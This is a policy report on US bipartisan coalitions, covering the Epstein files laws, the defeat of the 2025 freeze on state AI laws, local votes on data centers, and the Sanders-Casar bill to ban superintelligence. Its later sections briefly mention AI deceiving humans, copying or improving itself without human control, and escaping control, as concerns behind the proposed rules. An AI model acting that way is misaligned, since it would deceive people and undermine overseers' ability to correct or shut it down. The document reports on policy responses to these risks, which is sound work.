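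In June 2026, both chambers of Congress passed a resolution against Trump's war with Iran, and avoided a veto by using a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. The Senate passed it 50 to 48 on the tenth attempt because two Republicans were absent, according to the University of Georgia's *On 10th attempt, Senate votes to stop Iran war*. But the Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress cannot make law without presenting it to the president, and even the office of Sen. Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat who voted for the resolution, describes it as non-binding.

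### The 218th signature

Khanna had worked against the Yemen war with Thomas Massie, the Kentucky Republican who had also fought the NSA's phone records program. In July 2025 they worked together again, this time on the Epstein files. The Justice Department and the FBI had just announced that they would publish nothing more about Epstein, who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. Trump had campaigned on releasing the files, and many of his supporters were furious.

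Massie and Khanna introduced the Epstein Files Transparency Act to force the release of the files. Speaker Mike Johnson said a House committee's investigation was enough, so on September 2 Massie filed a discharge petition, which needed 218 signatures.

Democrats could supply almost all of the signatures, but it was hard to find Republicans who would openly defy Johnson and Trump. In July, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia promised to sign, saying that she would "never protect pedophiles or the elites and their circles," according to the Washington Examiner's *Marjorie Taylor Greene and Eric Burlison join Thomas Massie discharge petition* (2025). Burlison, a Missouri Republican, also backed the petition that week, "with great reservation," but he was not among the final signers. The four Republicans who signed were Massie, Greene, Lauren Boebert of Colorado and Nancy Mace of South Carolina.

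James Walkinshaw, a Democrat who won a special election in Virginia in September, was one of the last two members to sign. The count then stayed at 217. Adelita Grijalva, an Arizona Democrat who had promised to sign, won her seat on September 23, but Johnson said he would swear her in only when the House returned from a recess that lasted through the government shutdown. Democrats pointed out that he had sworn in two Florida Republicans in April while the House was out of regular session. Grijalva waited 50 days, the longest such delay in recent history, according to PolitiFact.

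Members can take their names off a petition until it reaches 218 signatures, so the White House had only hours left to persuade signers to withdraw. On November 12 Trump tried to call Mace. NewsNation's *Discharge petition to force House vote on Epstein files succeeds* reports that the attorney general, her deputy and the FBI director planned to meet Boebert the same day. They met in the Situation Room, which presidents usually use for military crises. Neither woman withdrew her name, and Grijalva signed the petition minutes after she was sworn in that afternoon.

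### Trump's reversal

Under the petition's formal timetable, a vote was expected in December, but Johnson agreed to hold one the following week. Trump, who was still calling the matter a hoax, broke publicly with Greene and said he would support a primary challenger against her. According to Fortune (2025), Massie told Republicans who feared the same treatment that "the record of this vote will last longer than Donald Trump's presidency."

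By that weekend dozens of Republicans who had not signed were preparing to vote yes. On Sunday, November 16, Trump told House Republicans to support the bill because they had "nothing to hide." The House passed it two days later, 427 to 1. The Senate agreed to it within hours without a recorded vote, and Trump signed it on November 19.

Only four Republicans had signed the petition, but more than 200 voted for the bill. The 427 votes are therefore weak evidence of how many members would have taken a risk for it. Most Republicans joined after the vote had become unavoidable and Trump had removed the penalty for voting yes. Trump also gave up less than one might infer from the margin, because he was about to lose in the House anyway and could have ordered the Justice Department to release the files without a law.

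Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, cast the only vote against, warning that publishing a criminal investigation would expose witnesses and other innocent people.

### What the Justice Department released

The law gave the department 30 days to publish all its unclassified records on Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell, the associate convicted of helping him abuse girls. The department could withhold material that would identify victims or endanger an active investigation, but not to spare officials or public figures embarrassment.

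The department missed the December 19 deadline. In early January it had posted fewer than 13,000 documents and had 400 lawyers reviewing as many as two million more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Epstein files deadline is long gone. When will more docs be released?*. On January 30 the Department of Justice (2026) announced that it had published 3.5 million pages and complied with the act.

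The Justice Department had collected more than 6 million pages. It said it withheld the pages it didn't publish because they were duplicates, legally privileged or contained sensitive information about victims. Massie says the department is unlawfully holding back about 3 million files. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the withheld pages, but the department plainly handled the published ones badly. It left some survivors' names visible while blacking out those of possible accomplices, and it admitted redaction errors in February. By the end of that month it had taken down more than 47,000 files, according to CBS News' *Justice Department watchdog launches probe into compliance with Epstein files law*. Higgins's warning proved partly right, though careful redaction would have prevented much of the harm.

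Massie and Khanna, who wrote the law, had little power to make the department do better. Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, told a federal judge in January that the act let nobody sue and that the two men had no standing to ask for an independent monitor. But another judge, Emmet Sullivan, held in June that private parties could enforce the act through a general law on government agencies. He ordered the department to hand over certain records or explain why it had withheld them. ABC News' *DOJ declines to turn over additional Epstein files, says redactions were appropriate* (2026) reports that the department declined to hand them over and defended its redactions.

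The coalition had also shrunk. When asked in January about the missed deadline, Boebert said, "I've done what I had to do for Epstein," according to Lubin, in *The Epstein files deadline passed a month ago*. Greene left Congress that month, and Massie lost his primary in May to a challenger Trump had endorsed.

### A second bill and the chance of a veto

Massie started another petition in the summer of 2026 for a bill that would let survivors, state attorneys general and members of Congress sue over withheld records. It reached 218 signatures on November 11, a day after a Republican-led House committee criticized the department's handling of the release. All 214 Democrats signed, along with Massie, Mace, Ralph Norman of South Carolina and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. WOKV's *Discharge petition on 2nd Epstein files bill secures 218 signatures* (2026) notes that all four Republicans were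 leaving Congress, so party leaders had few ways to punish them.

The House passed the bill 419 to 4 on December 1, and the Senate passed it unanimously the next day. The White House had looked for a Republican senator willing to block it and found none, according to The New Republic's *Trump on Edge as Senate Passes Epstein Files Bill Despite His Plea*. The Justice Department objects that the bill would make it violate court orders, reveal victims' names and punish career lawyers for doing their jobs. Massie told reporters that covering up is not the lawyers' job, according to KIOS's *Second Epstein transparency bill heads to Trump after a unanimous Senate vote* (2026).

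Trump said on December 4 that the bill had not yet reached him and that he would look at it. If he does nothing, it becomes law ten days after he receives it, not counting Sundays, unless Congress has adjourned and he cannot return it.

Both votes were far above the two-thirds that an override requires, but members do not always vote the same way after a veto. In December 2025 Trump vetoed Boebert's bill to help finish a water pipeline in Colorado, though it had passed both chambers without opposition. He cited the cost to taxpayers, while Boebert wondered publicly whether he was retaliating against her. The House failed to override the veto because most Republicans switched sides. During his first term Trump also vetoed cross-party resolutions against his border emergency, arms sales to the Gulf and hostilities with Iran, and every override attempt failed. Congress overrode only one of his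 ten first-term vetoes, on the annual defense authorization, which leaders of both parties wanted.

### Why one measure became law

| | Yemen resolution | First Epstein law |
|---|---|---|
| How supporters forced a vote | War Powers Resolution | Discharge petition |
| Final House vote | 247 to 175 | 427 to 1 |
| Final Senate vote | 54 to 46 | No recorded vote |
| President's final position | Veto | Signature |
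| Who had to carry it out | The president and the Pentagon | The Justice Department |
| Result | Override failed, 53 to 45 | Partial release of the files |

In both cases, the whole Democratic Party supplied most of the votes and a few Republicans made up the difference, so neither measure relied on the wings of the two parties alone. The Yemen resolution reached Trump only after Democrats had won the House and every Democratic senator had come to support it. Every House Democrat signed the Epstein petition, and Republicans held the House so narrowly in 2025 that four Republican signatures were enough.

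The two measures differed most in how much Republican voters cared. Few Americans followed the war in Yemen, and the public attention that Khashoggi's murder brought had faded by the time of the veto, so a Republican senator could side with Trump at little risk. But many of Trump's voters wanted the Epstein files released, and Republican members feared those voters as well as the president.

Neither measure did much harm to an industry. The Yemen resolution did not restrict arms sales, although weapons makers and Saudi Arabia's lobbyists had an interest in the alliance it criticized. The Epstein law threatened the reputations of some very rich people, but no trade association would lobby in public for their privacy. The government had to commit hundreds of lawyers' time and give up control over its own files.

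Both measures also depended on the administration they targeted to comply. Even if the Senate had overridden the Yemen veto, Trump could have kept insisting that American forces were not in hostilities, and courts usually avoid such disputes. The Justice Department, whose own conduct was in question, decided which pages of the Epstein files the public would see.

The Yemen resolution never became law, so it doesn't count as a major law, whatever its effect on Saudi Arabia. The Epstein law forced the release of a huge number of records against a president's wishes, and some prominent people lost positions over what the records contained. But it is a modest law, though it was hard to pass, because it covers one criminal case, requires one release of documents and puts little burden on any organized interest.

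### Disclosure and regulation

A disclosure law like this is a poor guide to the prospects of a law that regulates an industry. Opponents of the Epstein bill had to defend secrecy about sex crimes, while companies facing regulation can talk about jobs, prices and foreign competitors, and their lobbyists can offer a milder bill for members to support instead. The coalition also had few details to settle, because left and right could both demand "all the files" and argue only about exceptions. To halt AI training, they would have to agree on where to set the threshold, who would inspect and when the halt would end.

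A discharge petition can still work for regulation. In 2002, 218 House members used one to force a vote on the McCain-Feingold campaign finance bill, which banned unlimited donations to the national parties and so cost both a great deal of money. The bill became law within two months. But its sponsors had been negotiating the text for years, the Senate had already passed a version, and the leaders of the Senate's Democratic majority wanted it.

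Petitions have become more common, with eight succeeding in the Congress that ends in January 2027, according to WOKV. But they don't bind the Senate, where both Epstein bills passed quickly because no senator would object in public. A senator would almost certainly object to a bill to halt AI training, as happened with the Kids Online Safety Act, and the bill would then need floor time and 60 votes for cloture.

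A president who opposed such a halt could also weaken it after it passed, by appointing people who would approve doubtful training runs or rarely carry out inspections. Courts might correct some of that, but slowly. Sullivan's order to the Justice Department came six months after the deadline for releasing the Epstein files, and an AI company can finish training a model in less time.

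## AI fights since 2025 over state laws and data centers

The left and right have already worked together on AI several times, mostly to stop something. Since 2025 they have kept Congress from overriding state AI laws and voted against new data centers in dozens of towns. The fight over state laws began with a clause in Donald Trump's 2025 budget bill.

### A ten-year freeze in a budget bill

In May 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed a "learning period" in which governments would hold off on burdensome new AI rules. He cited a 1998 moratorium on internet taxes as the model. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the proposal at a hearing in May 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told him that a single, light federal approach sounded great.

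Days later Brett Guthrie, the House committee chair who would later negotiate the KIDS Act, put a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation into the House's budget text. Hendrix (2025), in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, quotes the clause, which barred states and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models." It covered even existing laws, and Congress had no federal rules ready to replace them. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who defended the clause, said nobody wanted the freeze to last ten years and Congress needed to "get its act together."

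The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, after exempting state laws with criminal penalties from the clause, as IAPP reported. Opposition grew only afterward. Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had not known about the clause and would have voted no because of it. A no vote from her would have defeated the bill, though Republican leaders might have dropped the clause to keep her support.

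Because Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, which is limited to budget matters, Cruz made the freeze a condition of federal money. The bill offered $500 million for AI projects through a broadband program, and states that regulated AI heavily would get none of it. The Senate parliamentarian accepted this version, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

After the rewrite, the freeze did not need 60 votes, but it faced new opposition. Opponents warned that states could also lose money from the rest of the program, which was worth about $42 billion. Cruz's side disputed this, but the threat to popular internet grants led people with no strong views on AI to oppose the freeze. Axios (2025) concluded that linking the freeze to broadband had backfired.

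### Who wanted states to keep their laws

Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the freeze, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led the governors. Their argument that the federal government should not take away a state's power to protect its citizens appealed to conservatives regardless of their views on AI.

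Many of the laws at risk protected children. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had just helped pass one such law, and the state legislature would not meet in regular session again for two years. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote that the freeze would let companies market dangerous products with impunity.

The longshore workers' union said the freeze would stop states from protecting workers against automation in ports, warehouses and hospitals, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The Writers Guild of America East urged people to call their senators.

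The populist right opposed the freeze on state AI laws mainly because it distrusted large technology firms. Many conservatives believed social media companies had suppressed their speech during the pandemic and around elections. Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) describes how the activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's podcast and told listeners to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists." On the left, Bernie Sanders and Edward Markey also opposed the freeze. Almost none of these people had to compromise with one another, because they all wanted Congress to delete the same clause.

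Supporters of the freeze on state AI laws included White House AI adviser David Sacks, the commerce secretary and the Republican leaders of both chambers. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) calls the freeze the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta.

### The compromise that lasted a day

Marsha Blackburn was the loudest Republican critic of the freeze in the Senate. Tennessee had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects musicians against AI copies of their voices, and she did not want Congress to override it. On June 29, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the freeze to five years and exempt state laws on child safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness. *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, cites a report that she also hoped Cruz would then advance her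 Kids Online Safety Act.

A state law qualified for an exemption only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. If Tennessee sued a company under the ELVIS Act for selling a program that imitates a country singer, the company could argue that the act burdens AI because restricting such programs is one of its purposes. If a court agreed, the exemption written for the ELVIS Act would not cover it.

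The legal research group LawAI spotted the problem, and more than 130 organizations signed a letter about it. Bannon and Davis also contacted Blackburn's office. Cruz would not remove the wording, according to IAPP, and on Monday night Blackburn abandoned the deal. She joined Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, in an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 after 4 a.m. on July 1. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) confirms the count from the official record. The Senate passed the rest of the budget bill later that day, 51 to 50.

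### Why 99 to 1 misleads

If all 47 Democrats in the Senate voted to strike the freeze, opponents needed four of the 53 Republicans, because an amendment fails on a tie. Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, names Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as rebels. Those three would have brought the total to 50, and Blackburn made it 51.

The compromise might have failed even with Blackburn's support, since Susan Collins of Maine also put her name to the final amendment. But Cruz said it would have "passed easily." *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that one opponent, Jim Steyer, the head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said that only hours before the vote, the freeze had looked as if it might survive.

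Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the remaining supporters had little reason to go on record for a losing provision that their governors disliked. Axios (2025) reported that Cruz offered to accept her amendment by voice vote, which records no names, but she asked for a roll call. Cruz then voted for the amendment. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the whole budget bill, voted no. The number of senators who would have fought the freeze even if doing so hurt them was probably closer to 51 than to 99.

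The victory is also weak evidence of support for slowing AI down. Transformer argues that it was mainly a victory for opponents of the technology industry, although AI safety groups did much of the organizing. Blackburn had accepted a freeze when she thought it spared laws on children and artists, so Transformer thinks a freeze limited to state laws on extreme AI risks would probably have passed. Nobody has tested that guess, but it fits what the Republican opponents said at the time. The 17 governors endorsed Trump's goal of "American AI dominance" in the same letter that attacked the freeze. Paxton wanted Texas to remain a "light touch" state. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation said all conservatives agreed on the need to beat China. They defended a state's right to regulate chatbots, but most would probably oppose a national halt to AI training.

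### Preemption after the freeze

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, when Trump called on Congress to override state AI laws in the annual defense bill or a separate one. The defense bill could not clear the Senate without Democratic votes, and several Republican lawmakers and governors also objected. On December 2 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the defense bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). The final text left preemption out, so this time the coalition defeated an explicit request from the president without a recorded vote.

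Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11 that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the Commerce Department would identify state laws that conflict with national policy and withhold some broadband money from the states that have them. The broadband program had about $21 billion left over. According to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's summary, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order left room for state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure and the states' own purchases of AI.

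An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one did not overturn any, as the law firm Taft's *Executive Order 14365* notes. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that the president has no authority to ban state AI regulation. But a state may change its law under pressure before a court rules. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over it, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced it with a law based mainly on notice to the public. The lawsuits were not the only pressure, as Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed both laws, had supported a federal freeze on state AI laws a year earlier.

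In Utah, a letter from the White House was enough to stop an AI bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had written the bill to make the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On February 12 the White House told the state Senate's Republican leader that the bill was "unfixable," and it died in that chamber. Broadband Breakfast reports that Fiefia then unseated a state senator in the June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. Republican voters in his district evidently did not hold the bill against him, though many things affect a primary.

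Congress has produced only drafts. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard." A House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, proposed freezing state AI laws for three years. The White House's June offer on child safety included a block of the same length. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides parts of laws like Colorado's. EPIC rejects that claim. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, a safety bill for the most advanced models, would displace a narrower set of state rules. Broadband Breakfast reports that its Democratic sponsor now wants to let states go further than the federal standard.

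The coalition that stopped preemption in Congress has less control over the administration, which can sue states, withhold money or write to state legislative leaders.

### The case for one national rule

The industry argues that because a company trains one model and offers it in every state, a strict law in California can change what people in Texas can use. Altman told Cruz that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of regulation. Large companies can hire lawyers for this, but Trump's order says that start-ups would have more trouble. In the order, Trump also objects that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders.

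Supporters of preemption also say that compliance work and delay would make American companies lose their lead over China, and that the Chinese government would not impose the same burden on Chinese companies. Thierer added that people would still be protected during a freeze on new AI laws, because states could apply older laws on fraud, civil rights and defective products.

Opponents replied that many industries already cope with rules that differ from state to state. They also doubted that Congress would write a national standard once the freeze removed the pressure to do so. Blackburn pointed out that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy and AI fakes, while states had acted.

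The case for a single national rule is strong for a few subjects, such as how a developer tests a model before release, because the same test can serve every state. It is weaker for how landlords or schools use AI, because states have always regulated landlords and schools. It did not justify the 2025 clause, which would have suspended state rules without replacing them. Paxton and Cantwell both said they would accept some federal standard, so a bill with real national requirements might split the coalition that defeated the clause.

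### Sanders and Maine try for a halt

Politicians have tried harder to halt data centers than any other part of the AI industry. In March 2026 Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill to ban data center construction "until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation."

The design is clever because, under such a ban, companies would need Congress to pass an AI law before they could build again, which would give them a reason to lobby for one. The surveillance reformers of 2015 got that kind of leverage from an earlier Congress, but Sanders would first have to get his ban enacted. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* quotes a forecaster who put the ban's chances at "less than zero." Hawley said the bill reflected "the real concern people have," but did not endorse it.

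Understanding AI also doubts that opponents of data centers and people who fear superintelligence will remain allies. Many who fear superintelligence think complaints about data centers' water use are exaggerated. Some labor activists regard talk of human extinction as industry hype. Brian Merchant, who writes about AI and work, said Sanders's warnings about extinction had alienated part of the labor left. In a North Carolina congressional primary in March, a political fund led by an AI safety advocate backed the incumbent against a challenger Sanders had endorsed.

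Maine came closer to a halt in April 2026, when its legislature passed a temporary ban on large data centers. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it, objecting that it made no exception for a project that promised jobs at a former paper mill in the struggling town of Jay. Legislators failed to override her. This one project was enough to stop the bill even though Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office, a kind of party support that an AI pause lacks in Congress.

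Congress has so far tried to address the complaints without imposing a halt. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and direct energy regulators to protect households from the costs of supplying data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### The local votes of November 2026

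On November 3, voters in ten states decided local ballot measures about data centers. Published counts of the results vary. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reported an early count of at least 33 places that voted to keep data centers out, Crowell & Moring wrote that voters passed over 40 restrictions, and Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cited a consultant's count of 44.

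Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections, has the most useful count because it sorts the measures by type. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 contests. They did so by approving a measure in only 27 of those 40, and in the other 13 they rejected one that would have helped or endorsed data centers.

| What voters did | Measures | States |
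|---|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 | California, Florida, Ohio |
| Approved a partial ban | 12 | Kansas, Maine, Ohio |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Approved zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 | Illinois, New Jersey, Ohio |
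| Rejected rezoning or another step toward construction | 6 | Nevada, Ohio |
| Rejected a review requirement for new development | 1 | North Dakota |

Twenty measures thus imposed a ban or moratorium of some kind. Many of the partial bans apply only to large facilities, and a common limit is 25 megawatts of electrical demand, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80 percent of voters supported limits, but none of the Illinois measures was binding.

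These places were not a random sample of the country. Citizens started more than half of the measures, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), and people seldom collect signatures where there is little opposition. But national polls also show opposition. In an August survey by the news site Heatmap, 75 percent of respondents opposed data centers in their own communities.

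Electricity bills worried people almost everywhere. Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, found that people in Ohio's cities, suburbs and farming areas were about equally concerned about them. The concern has some basis, since utilities sometimes spread the cost of new lines and power plants over all their customers. Heatmap found that press reports cited water most often as the reason for local opposition. Understanding AI considers the fear about water mistaken for the country as a whole, because farms and factories use far more than data centers, though a town with a small supply may still have reason to worry. People also objected to noise and to the loss of farmland and open space. Black-led groups in Memphis had fought air pollution from xAI's facility there, and organizers elsewhere took up their argument that companies put such facilities in Black neighborhoods.

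A warehouse that used as much power and made as much noise would have drawn many of the same objections.

### How far a local victory reaches

In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, population about 8,000, to oppose a billion-dollar data center. One organizer said the crowd ranged from young people in black with nose rings to grandmothers with walkers. The project needed a zoning exemption, so residents only had to persuade local officials to deny it. The township adopted a six-month moratorium in November, and the developer later withdrew. Heatmap counted more than 25 projects that developers canceled in 2025 after local opposition.

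Most of the November measures that passed created new rules rather than just refusing permission, which suggests that a left-right alliance can enact restrictions when a single majority vote is enough. A local initiative can pass without the support of a committee chair, a second chamber or 60 senators. The campaign group Data Center Resistance claims that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. If that is roughly right, money did not decide these votes. But the United States has no national ballot initiative, so supporters of a federal halt to AI training cannot use this route.

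Local opponents also succeed when a project goes somewhere else. After a developer withdrew its plan for a data center in Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed another about a hundred miles away. Many residents of Matthews got what they wanted, but the amount of computing power in the country may not have changed. People who fear superintelligence gain nothing if a training run moves to another county or to the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI has announced a large data center. They need a rule that covers every suitable site in the country, and eventually agreements with other governments.

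Enough local bans could still slow the industry by making new sites scarce. The bans will not affect most existing data centers, and state law often protects projects that have their permits. According to National Law Review, owners of these sites should benefit because they will face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents.

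## The campaign to ban superintelligence, 2025 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, has tried to build a left-right coalition for a nationwide limit on AI, which local bans on data centers cannot provide. Since October 2025 it has brought together socialists, Trump allies, scientists and clergy, starting with a one-sentence demand.

### The October 2025 statement

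The institute published its Statement on Superintelligence on October 22, 2025. The signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the project. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez later used the statement to justify their data center bill, as *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) shows.

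Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work that underlies modern AI, signed the statement. So did Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two broadcasters with large conservative audiences, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Bannon's listeners have little reason to trust a Canadian computer scientist, and few progressives trust Beck. Each signer vouched for the idea to a different audience, much as Gingrich and Meese had vouched for prison reform.

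The statement could attract such different people because it left out almost everything a law would need. It named no agency or penalty, and signers could disagree about whether Congress, the president or a treaty should impose the ban. It also did not restrict existing AI, whereas the halt at the level of GPT-4 proposed in the 2023 letter would have interrupted AI companies' current business.

The statement's two conditions would be hard to write into a statute. If a company says in 2030 that it can build superintelligence safely, and 70 percent of outside experts agree, the statement doesn't specify whether that is a broad consensus or who counts as an expert. It also doesn't specify whether an opinion poll would prove public support or whether Congress would have to vote.

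### The Pro-Human Declaration and the September assembly

In March 2026 the institute published a longer text, the Pro-Human AI Declaration. It contains 33 principles according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), an NPR report, though some other reports say 34. The principles cover human control of AI, concentrated power, family and childhood, personal liberty, and the legal responsibility of AI companies. The declaration repeats the demand for a ban on superintelligence until the two conditions are met. It also calls for people to always be able to shut down powerful systems, and for developers not to build AI that can copy or improve itself without human control.

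The longer list gave more people a reason to join. A mother whose son confided in a chatbot before his suicide may have no view on superintelligence, but she wants companies held responsible. A teachers' union may care most about who controls the technology in schools.

On September 15, 2026, nearly 300 people filled a Washington ballroom for the institute's Pro-Human Assembly. Scripps News reported that the speakers included Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, the sponsors of the Kids Online Safety Act. Other speakers included Chip Roy, a conservative House Republican from Texas; Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers; and Salvatore Cordileone, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco.

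Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other, and both attacked the "oligarchs" who run AI companies. Sanders talked about machines escaping human control, while Bannon told the audience "we're not doomers" and said he would not give the companies "carte blanche."

That weekend the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had themselves called for slower development. Bannon accused the companies of using the alarm to build "a moat, a cartel," meaning rules that would protect them from new competitors. His suspicion matters for any law because the federal permits for advanced AI that Sanders was about to propose could easily look like such protection.

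### What the Sanders-Casar bill would ban

Sanders announced his bill on September 3, the day OpenAI began releasing its Astra model. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on September 23 as S. 5493. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

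The bill treats three kinds of AI differently.

| | What counts | What the bill would do |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial superintelligence | AI that exceeds humans in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity | Ban it permanently |
| Systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics" | AI that can, for example, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify its own functions | Ban it, with federal supervision of the removal of dangerous abilities |
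| Advanced AI | AI trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations | Pause development, then require federal approval |

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary they issued with the announcement, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By the time they introduced the bill, superintelligence had to exceed human performance "across most domains," according to the release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

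The change could decide whether a company was breaking the law. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as a person. Under the September 3 wording, a prosecutor could have quoted him as evidence that OpenAI was selling a banned product. The later wording doesn't count a system as superintelligence if it only equals people, but it does count one that could overthrow the government, even if that system is poor at most other things.

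The list of precursor characteristics covers more of today's technology. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the list includes the capacity to deceive humans. Casar said the bill targets "recursive self-improvement," in which AI builds more capable versions of itself without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

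### The threshold and the pause

Whether the pause covered an AI system would depend on how many simple calculations, such as multiplying two numbers, were used to train it. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill sets the threshold at 10²⁵ calculations and requires the new department's secretary to adjust it every year.

Many companies could perform 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip, a 2022 model, does about 400 trillion useful operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 of them would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁵ in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

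The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that amount to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. The bill's pause would therefore start at a lower level than the one proposed in the 2023 letter, even though the most advanced systems are now far more capable. European Union law uses the same threshold to identify models that need extra safety checks, but it lets companies keep training them.

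An inspector can check a computing threshold from chips, electricity and time, without judging how intelligent a system is. But computation doesn't directly measure danger. As training methods improve, developers can build an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold would gradually miss systems it was meant to cover. The yearly adjustment could correct this, but it could also let a secretary friendly to the industry raise the threshold until it covered almost nothing.

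During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or deploy systems they had not yet released. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further to change its behavior. Companies use it to correct faults, so the pause could delay some safety repairs to models already in use.

The pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, which could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau had no Senate-confirmed director until July 2013 because Republicans who disliked the agency blocked the nominees. If opponents of the AI department obstructed it, they would prolong the pause. Delay favors AI companies today, but once the bill was law it would favor the people who wanted those companies to stop.

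### The new department and its penalties

The department would be cabinet-level, with a board of AI experts to advise it. After the pause, a company planning a new advanced model would have to give the department a plan before development and get its final approval before releasing the model publicly. The department could also order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

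People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from working in the industry. Companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property, and could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that this would force a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

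To prove recklessness, prosecutors must show that someone knew of a serious risk and took it anyway, but not that they wanted the result. That standard suits AI because an engineer who lost control of a system would rarely have meant to. During the sentencing fight of 2015, some conservatives wanted prosecutors to have to prove criminal intent for more federal crimes, and they would be hard to persuade to accept a recklessness standard. They would also have to accept the new cabinet department in the bill.

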